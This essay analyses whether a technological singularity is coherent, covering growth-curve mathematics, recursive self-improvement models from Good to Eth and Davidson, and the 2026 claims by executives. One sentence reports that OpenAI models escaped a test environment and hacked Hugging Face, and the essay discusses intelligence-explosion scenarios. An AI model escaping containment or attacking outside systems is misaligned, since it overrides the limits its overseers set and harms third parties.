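# Is a technological singularity a coherent idea when progress is measured across many fields?

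## What "inflection point", "singularity" and "discontinuity" mean

The technological singularity is a supposed event in which machine-driven progress outruns human understanding or control. In the usual account, machines become good enough at engineering to design better machines, which design still better ones, and technology then advances far faster than it ever has. Some people who take the idea seriously expect the curve of progress to bend sharply or shoot upward. Others reply that progress has long been exponential and will stay on the same smooth curve, or that each technology follows its own curve, which eventually flattens.

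People debate both whether the idea of a singularity makes sense and whether a singularity is likely. Someone can think the idea makes sense but the event is unlikely. Both questions depend on what sort of curve people have in mind. Several of the words used to describe these curves cause confusion because they have exact meanings that everyday usage blurs and, in one case, reverses.

### Growth rates and the shapes of growth

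A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity grows per unit of time. A town of 1,000 people that gains 100 in a year has grown by 10%. If it gains another 100 the next year, its growth rate falls to about 9%, even though it added the same number of people.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, which can be slow or fast. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives three examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A bank account paying 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23. Computing capacity grows about 60% a year under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that it doubles every 18 months. Felten adds that exponential growth is common in nature and society and does not make a quantity special.

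On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line. Each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. On an ordinary scale, the same growth seems to lie flat for years and then turn upward at a "knee". The knee is an artefact of the chart, and extending the time axis by twenty years moves it to the right. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, described this effect in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

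Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Its doubling time shrinks, and it curves upward on a logarithmic scale. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a constant 10% a year, compounded continuously, reaches e^(0.1t) after *t* years. If the growth rate instead starts at 10% and rises in proportion to the quantity, it reaches 20% a year when the quantity is 2 and 100% when it is 10. The quantity *x* then grows at a rate of 0.1x² per year, and equals 1/(1 − 0.1t) after *t* years.

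| Year | Constant rate | Rate proportional to the quantity | Growth rate in the proportional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% a year |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 20% a year |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 100% a year |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 1,000% a year |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

The two are hard to tell apart early on. At year 3 they are at 1.35 and 1.43, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. With a proportional rate, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take exactly ten years in total. This is called hyperbolic growth, and year 10 is its mathematical singularity, a finite date at which the formula gives an infinite value.

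Felten also notes that not all super-exponential growth ends this way. If the rate climbs by one percentage point every year, from 10% to 11% to 12%, the quantity reaches about 4.5 in year 10 and stays finite at every later date, because the rate depends on time and not on the quantity's size. The infinite value comes from feedback between the quantity's size and its growth rate, and that feedback can be weak. If the rate rises only with the tenth root of the quantity, the quantity still becomes infinite, but in year 100 instead of year 10.

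### Inflection points, jumps and trend breaks

An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. If the quantity in the example has a ceiling of 100, and its growth rate falls as it approaches that ceiling, it reaches 6.9 after 20 years, compared with 7.4 under unlimited exponential growth. It reaches 50 in about year 46, and from then on it adds less each year than the year before.

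That midpoint is the curve's inflection point in the strict sense, the place where a curve changes from bending upward to bending downward or the reverse. In popular speech, an inflection point is the moment when progress takes off. This is close to the opposite of the strict meaning on an S-curve, where growth in absolute terms begins to slow at the inflection point. The percentage growth rate shows the slowdown earlier, since it falls from the start and has halved by the midpoint. The exponential and hyperbolic curves in the table bend upward throughout, so they have no inflection point.

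An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential while it is still rising. Kevin Kenny, commenting on Felten's Princeton CITP post, remarked that many natural processes that look exponential are actually logistic, or S-shaped, and that the curve's past behaviour is little help in predicting the inflection point until that point is very near.

A jump, which some authors call a discontinuity, is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate. If a quantity growing at 10% a year gains ten years' worth of progress overnight and then goes back to 10%, it has jumped without a trend break, and a logarithmic chart shows a vertical step between two parallel lines. If its growth rate moves from 10% to 20% and stays there, the chart shows a kink with no step. The hyperbolic curve has neither a step nor a kink on the way to its singularity,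 so "singularity" and "discontinuity" are not synonyms, though they are often treated as such.

### From a conversation with von Neumann to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces it to the point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Its first known use for technology is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

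This is Ulam's paraphrase, so the term may be his. If either man meant "essential singularity" technically, it is an odd term for runaway growth, because in complex analysis a function near an essential singularity approaches no limit, not even infinity. The remark is about a break in human life and mentions no formula or thinking machine. In the obituary, it follows von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests may change and its present scientific curiosity may cease.

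In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's argument with von Neumann's term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and listed several routes, including superhuman computers, networks that "wake up", and intimate links between computers and their users. He argued that progress would be much faster once such an intelligence drove it, and might well include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale.

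Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway", though by the definitions above, a process whose steps keep getting shorter is super-exponential. He defined the singularity as the point past which "our models must be discarded" because a different reality has taken over. He wrote down no equation and predicted no infinite value. His evidence came partly from fellow writers, who kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully. For Vinge, then, the singularity is a limit of prediction caused by superhuman intelligence. He thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, and that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches.

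He also described an outcome that would show his idea was wrong. If nobody could automate the complexity of design work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, forming an S-curve, and the world would get a golden age that was also an end of progress.

### Four claims under one name

People now use "singularity" for at least four claims: that some measure of progress will become infinite at a finite date, that progress will jump, that its growth rate will rise and stay higher, and that no one can foresee the future beyond some point. The first claim requires a rising growth rate, but the claims are otherwise largely independent, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

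Felten knows of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity and holds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the second claim in a comment on the Princeton CITP post, writing that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, because technology and resources have limits. But he asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, and he thought most people would count a very large rise as a singularity. That seems right. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that predicts infinity must fail before the predicted date, but it can fail after the growth rate has risen a hundredfold. The impossibility of an infinite value therefore doesn't rule out a lasting rise in the growth rate.

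The claims also differ in what they require to make sense. Growth rates and jumps are properties of measured quantities. Technological progress, unlike computing capacity, has no agreed unit, and with many fields there are many quantities, any of which might jump while the others continue as before. The claim about prediction requires no unit, but it makes sense only for a particular forecaster and question, since people who could not guess what a superhuman engineer would build next could still predict the date of an eclipse. Vinge himself offered guesses about the world after the singularity, so even he did not treat it as completely unpredictable.

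### The dispute of 2026

All four claims were in circulation when a number of technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected their statements. Elon Musk made his in January. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its "foothills".

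Altman's statement drew the most argument. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast released on July 25, days after OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. That is a cause of fast progress, not one of the four outcomes. Altman's own essay of the year before had described a more gradual singularity, which "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, in which the break is unmistakable. He observed that on Altman's version, each new ability could pass for another sign that the transformation has arrived.

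In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that none of the executives had said what they meant by "singularity", and he tried several definitions. If it means technology growing beyond human control, people can still switch the machines off. If it means humans merging with AI through brain implants, that has plainly not happened. If it means that nobody can see ahead any longer, he thought that had not happened either. If it means Good's machine that far surpasses any human, he had a list of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best people should manage, and he counted no more than two that current systems could do. He made that count in the summer, before OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers in October addressing more than 370 open problems in mathematics, so it may be out of date, though the first three tests do not depend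 on it.

Altman had described a smooth curve that people are already climbing, and none of Marcus's tests applies to such a curve. Marcus even doubted that there would be "a single magic moment" that later generations would call the singularity. The two men nearly agree on the shape of the curve, but they disagree about how far along it AI has come and whether a stretch of smooth curve should be called a singularity.

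Others claimed that the growth rate was rising. In *Import AI 477*, a speech to the International Monetary Fund, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge's line about discarded models but drew a different lesson, that science as a whole, and not only AI, will speed up in the coming years. As evidence, Stripe reported that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year and that its typical new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. Figures like these show a change, but one year of data is not enough to distinguish a jump from a trend break, because only later years can show whether the higher growth lasts.

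Some of the disagreement is still about facts. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who accepted the same test but reached opposite verdicts. In December, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders, 2026), an earlier stage than he had announced in July. This time he was talking about foresight, and wanted governments to limit how far AI may surpass people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In Vinge's sense, the singularity has not arrived while people can still do this.

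## The case that machines designing machines will break the curve

People who expect progress to leave its old curve can grant that computing improved at a nearly constant growth rate for decades. They usually argue that this record is a poor guide to what happens once machines do the designing, because humans did it all that time. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects this argument but acknowledges that it has many advocates, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The argument starts with a three-sentence passage from 1965.

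### From one better machine to an explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition and drew the rest from it. Line by line, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
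4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on for many rounds. (Good leaves this unstated.)
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's explosion requires machines to keep designing better machines, since a single round would produce only one better machine, but he offers no argument that the process will repeat. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the repetition implicit in Good's passage. In his abstract, Good asserts it without argument, writing, "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

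Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at design, so it could build a machine more intelligent than any that people can build. Since people built the first machine, the second would be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and to every machine after it.

A sequence of ever more intelligent machines doesn't by itself amount to an explosion. If successive machines scored 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 on some scale of intelligence, and the gains kept halving, each would beat the last but none would ever reach 2. The argument also gives no timescale, and each machine might need a century to build the next. Chalmers also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between machines and people, and he allows that disasters, disinclination or deliberate prevention could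 stop the sequence. For the curve to break, the steps have to stay large and come quickly. To show that they could, defenders turn to an argument about who does the research.

### People as the fixed input

Machines already help to design machines. Engineers lay out each new chip on computers built from earlier ones, which raises the question of why this loop didn't produce runaway progress long ago. The usual answer is that the loop stays weak as long as it depends on human thinking. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, imagines giving engineers at the chip maker Intel sealed computers from 2018, or sending them back to machines from 1998. It doubts that either would change the pace of Moore's law by anything close to the difference in computing speed. The post admits that this is a guess, but it is plausible, because a faster computer doesn't make the engineer using it think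 faster.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) expressed the point in equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Let W be the world's engineering knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and suppose that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people do the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows at a steady rate and speed grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. The solution is then V = −1/t, which rises through negative values of t and becomes infinite at t = 0.

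In the version Moravec thought most realistic, people continue their research as before while computers contribute more and more. The growth rate of speed is then 1 + V times its old value, where V is now the machines' research as a fraction of people's. Suppose that human research alone would double speed every two years. About seven years before the singularity, machines do a tenth as much research as people, and the growth rate is only a tenth above its old value. Two years before, machines match people and the growth rate has doubled. Nearly all of the break comes in the last few years, so this model also predicts a long run of steady exponential growth. Steady growth in the historical record is therefore consistent with the model but can't do much to support it.

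Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, makes the same contrast more compactly. While an engineer of fixed intelligence I works on an AI of level A, the AI improves by kIA a year, where k is a constant, and growth is exponential. Once the AI is as good an engineer as the human, A replaces I, the improvement becomes kA² a year, and growth becomes hyperbolic. As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes the human brain is a hundred times ahead. Exponential growth closes that gap in ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. If the brain's lead is ten times larger, the singularity comes only five years later than that.

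Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) state in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that a feedback loop can speed up only if its output can become more of its input. Better AI software meets this condition because it lets the same computers run more copies of AI researchers, whereas better chips do not produce more chip designers.

Their precedent is world population, whose rising growth rate Christiano also cited. Population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, while the doubling that ended in 2000 took 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more inventors of farming methods, so the food supply more than doubled when the population did. But such acceleration can end. Kendiukhov dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to around 1970, and since then richer societies have not turned their extra output into extra people at the old rate.

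### Doubling times that shrink

Ray Solomonoff had already estimated when the break would come in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while only people work on it. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the research community would be twice as large and the cost would halve every two years.

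Solomonoff describes this loop with two equations. The community c, people and machines together, grows at the rate Rx, where R is the yearly spending on machines and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c, so a larger community makes computing cheaper faster, and the same spending then adds more mach
researchers. For any steady spending above zero, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, Solomonoff puts that date 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years away, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

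Solomonoff also estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain, which he thought enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would take the model to infinity in about 2036. He didn't believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations break down. He instead expected the research community to grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, which he compared to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and the rest of a century's advances in a single year. He wrote that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Transistors and integrated circuits had each continued the trend, but for undiscovered technologies he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

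Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the idea of a "speed explosion" but quotes a simpler version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on AI risk. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of research, and machines as able as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles. They now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. This is hyperbolic growth again, and the whole series of doublings fits into four years.

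The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that computer power is not smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument about the doublings. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that he had meant the series as an illustration of feedback, "not a technical argument", and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. But he thought some of its omissions made the series understate progress, because it counts only speed and he expected machines to gain in intelligence as well.

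### When each doubling is harder than the last

The four-year series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In research, each doubling usually takes more work than the last, because people find the easy improvements first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine how these diminishing returns affect the loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought.

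In their simplified model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. The same computers can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two of them finish it in a month and a half, and progress has sped up although the work got harder. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress has slowed. With Yudkowsky's two years in place of two months for the first doubling, the arithmetic gives these results:

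| Research each doubling needs, compared with the last | Years taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | All doublings within 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | All doublings within 8 years |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Exponential growth |
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Ever slower growth |

Rising difficulty alone does not prevent a break in the curve. Each doubling also doubles the research force, so growth speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

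### The exponent r

Models of this kind usually reduce to one equation, which Ord gives as dA/dt = kA^r. Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, k is a constant, and r expresses how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. When r is 0, A grows by the same amount each year. When r is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates but stays slower than exponential; at r = ½, A grows as the square of time. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and ends in a mathematical singularity. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, so the rows of the table correspond to r values of 2, about 1.4, 1 and about 0.4.

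In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that a value of r only slightly above 1 postpones the singularity but never removes it. Four years earlier, he had called his own assumption that speed grows exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He tried weaker assumptions, and to his surprise most still produced a singularity. It disappeared only when speed rose in proportion to knowledge.

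Whether A becomes infinite at a finite date depends heavily on the equation using a power of A. If A gains A log A per unit of time, its growth rate rises forever but A stays finite at every date, as Moravec also found. Ord puts more emphasis on such cases, and argues that the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop can also rule out a mathematical singularity.

To connect r to evidence, recent modellers start from a research equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it reads:

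dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many people working at once make less than twice the progress. The exponent β is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. The exponent on A, 1 − β, is therefore below 1, so with a constant number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's account, exponential progress has needed an exponentially growing population.

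Then let AI supply the labour. Suppose that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and that C is the amount of computing power available. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this becomes dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent, so growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a fixed number of human researchers gives an exponent of 0.5, while AI researchers on a fixed number of chips give an exponent of 1.1, which produces a singularity. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential even with complete automation.

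The derivation leaves out human labour, and its variable A represents efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also spend their time making AI more intelligent.

### Measuring the returns to software research

Eth and Davidson ask what these numbers are for AI software. They imagine a system that can do every task in AI research, with hardware held fixed from the day it exists. Progress would be faster from the start, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. A company that had just trained such a system could therefore run many copies, perhaps equal to millions of top researchers. They add that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought, which would greatly reduce that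 number for a while. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, and suppose that the new workforce could shorten this to a month or two. That would break the trend whatever happened next. Whether the growth rate then keeps rising depends on the returns to research.

The returns to software research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If the returns are above 1, progress accelerates. Because the definition doesn't depend on who does the research, the returns can be estimated from human work before machines take over. For example, if efficiency doubles every nine months and cumulative research doubles every thirteen, the returns are about 1.4.

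The research group Epoch AI reached the same central estimate for image recognition by a more careful method. It compared efficiency gains between 2012 and 2022 with the number of people publishing on the subject, and its 90% range was 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Four of the five central estimates exceed 1. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition because it is the closest of the five to modern AI, and they mention preliminary work in which Epoch found an equal or higher value for language models.

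They then adjust for the scenario's fixed hardware. During the years that Epoch measured, AI researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments, which may account for part of the progress. Without that growth, ideas might run out sooner. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from runs with less than a thousandth of the computing power. After weighing these points, they settle on a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.

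This range covers very different futures. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. At returns of 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings finishes in three and a half months. At 1.2, a central estimate that Davidson and colleagues quote from related work, it finishes in about nine months. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the fourth arrives only after fifteen months. Progress can still be fast for a time at some returns below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that returns of 0.7 would improve software about thirtyfold in the first year, which is perhaps comparable to the recent pace of AI progress with hardware growth included.

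Eth and Davidson also write r for the returns, but it is a different number from the exponent in Ord's equation. In Jones's terms, the returns are λ divided by β. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, returns of 1.2 correspond to an exponent of about 1.17. The two numbers pass 1 together, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge weaknesses in the estimates. A count of authors is a rough measure of research. Epoch's image-recognition figure concerns the computing power needed to train a system, while the loop depends on the computing power needed to run one, though OpenAI found that the two fell at nearly the same pace. The months needed to train each new system could also slow the loop, though they expect this to delay an explosion more than prevent it. The most serious weakness is that the method assumes each doubling of research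 yields a fixed number of doublings of software. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as the steady fall in the cost of solar panels and transistors as production grew. Eth and Davidson think this assumption fits better than the alternatives but warn that an error here could turn their analysis "on its head".

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues use such figures to estimate the chance that acceleration can be sustained. They put it at about 50% if AI improves only software. It rises to about 65% if AI also designs better chips, since the returns to chip research appear to be well above 1, and to about 80% if robots also build the chips, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots even if no one improves the design. These estimates ignore regulation and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues also expect any acceleration to end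 near some physical limit, making it one part of an S-curve.

### The loop can fizzle

None of this justifies the word "unquestionably", because Good's premises are compatible with every row of the table, including the one in which each machine improves on the last but progress still slows. Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, illustrates this objection with computer chess. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while the playing strength of chess programs, measured on the Elo scale that players use, rose in nearly a straight line. If exponential improvements in inputs produce only linear gains in ability, a machine that is better at design need not set off an explosion.

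The chess example is less decisive than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Neither unit measures how much faster a better machine would do research, which the loop depends on. Eth and Davidson try to avoid this problem by counting any gain in ability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's research output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This is the right unit for the question, but it is hard to measure, and most of their data are about efficiency.

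Those who expect a break can therefore accept that a loop may die out without giving up their position. They no longer need Good's certainty, only returns that stay above 1 for long enough, and people can measure those returns. Eth and Davidson ask AI companies to track their software progress and disclose the figures to trusted third parties, so that signs of acceleration become known before the loop has closed.

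## The case that progress stays smooth or levels off

Some sceptics try to rule out a sudden break in progress without measuring returns to research. One group argues that technology grows exponentially and that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so no point on it counts as a "singularity". Another argues that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve, so growth will slow before anything drastic happens. These arguments lead to opposite forecasts, though some critics use both.

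### No point on an exponential is special

The proof takes two lines. Let a quantity be e^(kt) at time *t*, where *k* is its growth rate. Then *s* years later it is

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt)

Waiting *s* years multiplies an exponential curve by e^(ks), which does not depend on *t*. The curve therefore keeps its shape, and a chart of any fifty years matches a chart of any other fifty once the vertical axis is rescaled.

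Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that the 21st century would bring about a thousand times as much technological progress as the 20th, because the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings do multiply the rate by about a thousand, but on the same assumption every century brings about a thousand times as much progress as the one before, so the 21st would not be exceptional.

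Kurzweil also wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. In response, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew the same exponential four times in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), stretching the vertical scale from one drawing to the next. The apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. If the knee seems to lie where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, then for a curve growing continuously at 10% a year, making the maximum of the vertical axis 100 times smaller moves the knee 46 years earlier.

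In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes that if the singularity is the nearly vertical stretch at the end of an exponential chart, it appears wherever the chart ends.

Kelly also criticized Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall along a line that approaches zero at the present day. Kelly thought that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving then.

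He was largely right, because the next event on the list must also lie in the past, so the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event. The gaps therefore have to shrink towards zero near the present, whatever the history. We can check this against a list of milestones published by Modis, who had collected the data that Kurzweil used. For each milestone since the first cities, the gap before the next one is between 41% and 90% of the milestone's age in 2000. If we leave out events after 1800 and measure ages from that year, the range is 45% to 93%.

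Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis should not be extended, that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that the level a curve has reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve looked identical on a logarithmic chart, but the consequences were far larger.

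This is a good reply, and it makes the moment special because of conditions in the world rather than the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's own parable of the lily pads works the same way. The pads cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The growth rate doesn't change at 1%. That level matters because the lake is finite, which also means that the growth is about to stop.

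When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition is a change in the rules and has nothing to do with the rate of growth. Kelly conceded that he had conflated the two, and said a phase transition could come "any day now". The proof about exponentials does not rule that out.

### Machines have helped to build machines before

People who expect smooth progress can argue that technology has long been used to improve technology, and that the effect so far has been the steady growth on record. A lathe can cut the screws for a more accurate lathe. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, can translate the code of its own successor. Chip designers have relied on software for decades, and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, listed computer-aided design among the resources that sustain the exponential growth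 of computing. Kelly suggested that if evolution counts as a kind of learning, intelligence has been improving itself all along without a break.

The reply already given for Intel's engineers applies here too, since people stayed in every one of those loops. Suppose a chip takes 100 weeks of human work to design and software takes over half of it. However fast the software becomes, 50 weeks of human work remain. If software takes over 99 weeks' worth, one week remains. The design time depends entirely on the speed of the machines only when software does all the work. A long history of partial automation is therefore compatible with a break from the trend once automation is complete. The gradual spread of design software may even have been necessary to keep growth steady as improvements became harder to find.

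Vinge's 1993 essay already treated programs for algebra and for computer-aided design and manufacturing as part of the approach to the singularity. He wrote that they had taken over most low-level drudgery and that the truly productive work was falling to an ever smaller elite. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, grant that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, but they think this time may differ in how much of the work AI takes over. They cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Humans were more closely involved in the other three-quarters, so this loop, too, is still partly human, but probably no earlier design tool gained ground so quickly.

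The proof about exponentials shows that no point is special if growth is exponential, but it assumes that *k* is constant, so it cannot settle whether growth will stay exponential. By contrast, on the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 − 0.1t) from the table of growth curves, the number of years left before the singularity is always one divided by the growth rate, which gives ten years at 10% and two years at 50%. Someone on that curve could calculate the date of the singularity from the current growth rate, and that date would not keep moving later.

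A defender of the smooth curve can still expect *k* to change. In the essay where he described progress as "one smooth curve", Altman called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be different. A curve can stay smooth while its growth rate rises that much, as long as it doesn't jump.

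### Kurzweil's singularity without infinity

Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of a singularity, but most of his argument is about smooth curves. His law of accelerating returns holds that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its progress is exponential. As the process becomes more useful, people also put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of a talk that year, even the dot-com crash did not show up on his curve of American online sales.

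Kurzweil's mathematical model assumes that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge, W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, the one case in which Moravec's singularity disappeared. Kurzweil considered the first assumption conservative, since separate improvements to a computer multiply one another's effects.

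He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, so that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to spending times V. He gives the result as only an exponential of *t*², but his equations lead to a double exponential. The growth rate depends on spending, which rises over time, rather than on the size of V, so V stays finite at every date. The extra acceleration requires spending to keep growing exponentially. If computing came to take up a fixed share of a steady economy, this part of the model would return to a constant growth rate.

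Kurzweil found that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to 20th-century machines implies these doubling times:

| Year | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 14 months |
| 2045 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 4 months |

Ray Kurzweil puts the singularity at about 2045, but that year isn't a special point in his formula. Dates like this come from comparing computers with brains. In 2001, for example, he expected $1,000 of computing to match the computing power of all human brains combined by about 2049.

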